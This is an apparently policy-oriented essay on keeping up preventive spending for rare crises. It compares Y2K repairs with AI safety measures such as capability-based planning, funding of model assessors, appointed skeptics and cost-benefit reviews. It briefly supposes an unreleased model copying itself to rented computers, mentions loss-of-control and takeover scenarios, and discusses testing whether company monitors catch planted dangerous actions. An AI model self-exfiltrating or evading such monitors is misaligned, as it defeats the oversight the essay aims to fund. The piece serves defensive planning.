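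In the pilot, the researchers themselves rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, so the results are only suggestive. Coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to change the course of the crisis, which lowered the score for mobilizing institutions to 0.04 and raised the score for containing a model already in use to 0.32. All but one of the 13 abilities usually needed preparation before the crisis, and some scenarios about loss of control needed 12 of them at once.

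If a fuller study confirms this, governments could begin with cheap steps that do not depend on any forecast. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators already exist. For example, officials can work out now who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, which agency would take charge and whether that agency could legally order a shutdown.

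Governments cannot use the method to decide when to spend the money, and its scenarios go out of date. US planning scenarios from the mid-2000s still influenced official lists long after the threats had changed. The researchers want planners to agree in advance on the developments that would trigger a revision, another use of thresholds.

### Who pays, and how the work could stop

Y2K money ended with the emergency. The arrangements that might replace a single date depend on different people and could fail in different ways.

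| Arrangement | What keeps the work going | Who pays | How it could lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalog of exploited flaws | Attackers keep using new flaws | CISA for the list, each agency for its repairs | CISA withdraws the directive, or agencies miss dates without consequences |
| Quantum-resistant encryption | Official dates and updates from large suppliers | The owners of the systems | Owners change methods once and discard the inventory |
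| A company's own thresholds | Tests of each new model | The company | The company weakens the threshold or tests less |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Nothing yet, since competitors have not agreed | Undecided | One large company refuses to join |
| Embedded assessors | Access agreements and the right to publish | Varies; METR has relied mainly on donations | The company ends the access or donors lose interest |
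| Capability-based planning | Regular revision of the scenarios | A government that adopts it | No agency owns it and the list goes stale |

In most of these cases, the people the work would inconvenience can also stop it. National banks in the United States, by contrast, pay fees that fund the agency examining them, and they cannot end the examination by refusing to pay. A similar fee on the largest AI developers would give assessors an income that depended on neither donors nor the companies' goodwill. The fee would require a law, and the assessors would need protection from becoming too close to the companies that fund them.

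### Appointed skeptics and a review afterwards

Funding also has to stay steady through years when nothing happens, and one of Quiggin's proposals bears on this. Because fear of blame had kept doubters quiet, he wanted organizations to appoint someone whose job is to doubt. An appointed skeptic can object without risking a career. Quiggin's model was the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", an official who collected the evidence against making someone a saint. By his account, Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the sixteenth century combined. Quiggin took this as a sign that the office had been a real obstacle.

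He also wanted every large prevention program to be followed by an evaluation comparing its costs with its benefits. He thought prevention needed this most because its success leaves so little to see. He doubted that either reform would have stopped the overspending on Y2K, but thought they might have reduced it and moved some of the money from date repairs to general disaster preparation.

Both reforms would also help the defenders of the spending, which was not Quiggin's purpose. A record of what the repairs found is much better evidence than a quiet year. Take the observer from the earlier calculation, whose belief that the threat was serious stood at 47 percent after the quiet night. Suppose that an independent evaluation then examines the repairs. If the threat was serious, there is an 80 percent chance that it finds many faults that would have stopped vital systems. If the threat was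 minor, the chance is 10 percent. Finding such faults raises the observer's belief to

(0.8 × 0.47) / (0.8 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.53) ≈ 0.88

Finding none lowers the estimate to about 17 percent. Either result changes the observer's estimate a lot. Defenders would have to accept that the evaluation might weaken their case, as it probably would have for elevators in 1999.

An appointed skeptic makes an evaluation more convincing by writing down objections before anyone knows the outcome. In 1998 a skeptic might have predicted that almost no embedded chips would fail, and named the tests that would settle the question. Managers could have stopped checking chips when the results came in, and kept the test results for bank programs to show critics in 2000. Raters in capability-based planning similarly give their reasons before their scores.

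METR questions companies' claims that their models are safe, and someone should also question claims that a particular safeguard is worth its cost. Evaluating a safeguard would be easiest for the vulnerability catalog, where CISA could compare agencies that repaired a flaw in time with organizations that did not. An evaluator could also count the dangerous actions that a company's monitors caught, and plant others to test how many the monitors miss. An AI takeover has never happened, so there are no cases to count, but an evaluator could still check whether the government's drills worked and whether the people named in the plan knew they were in it.
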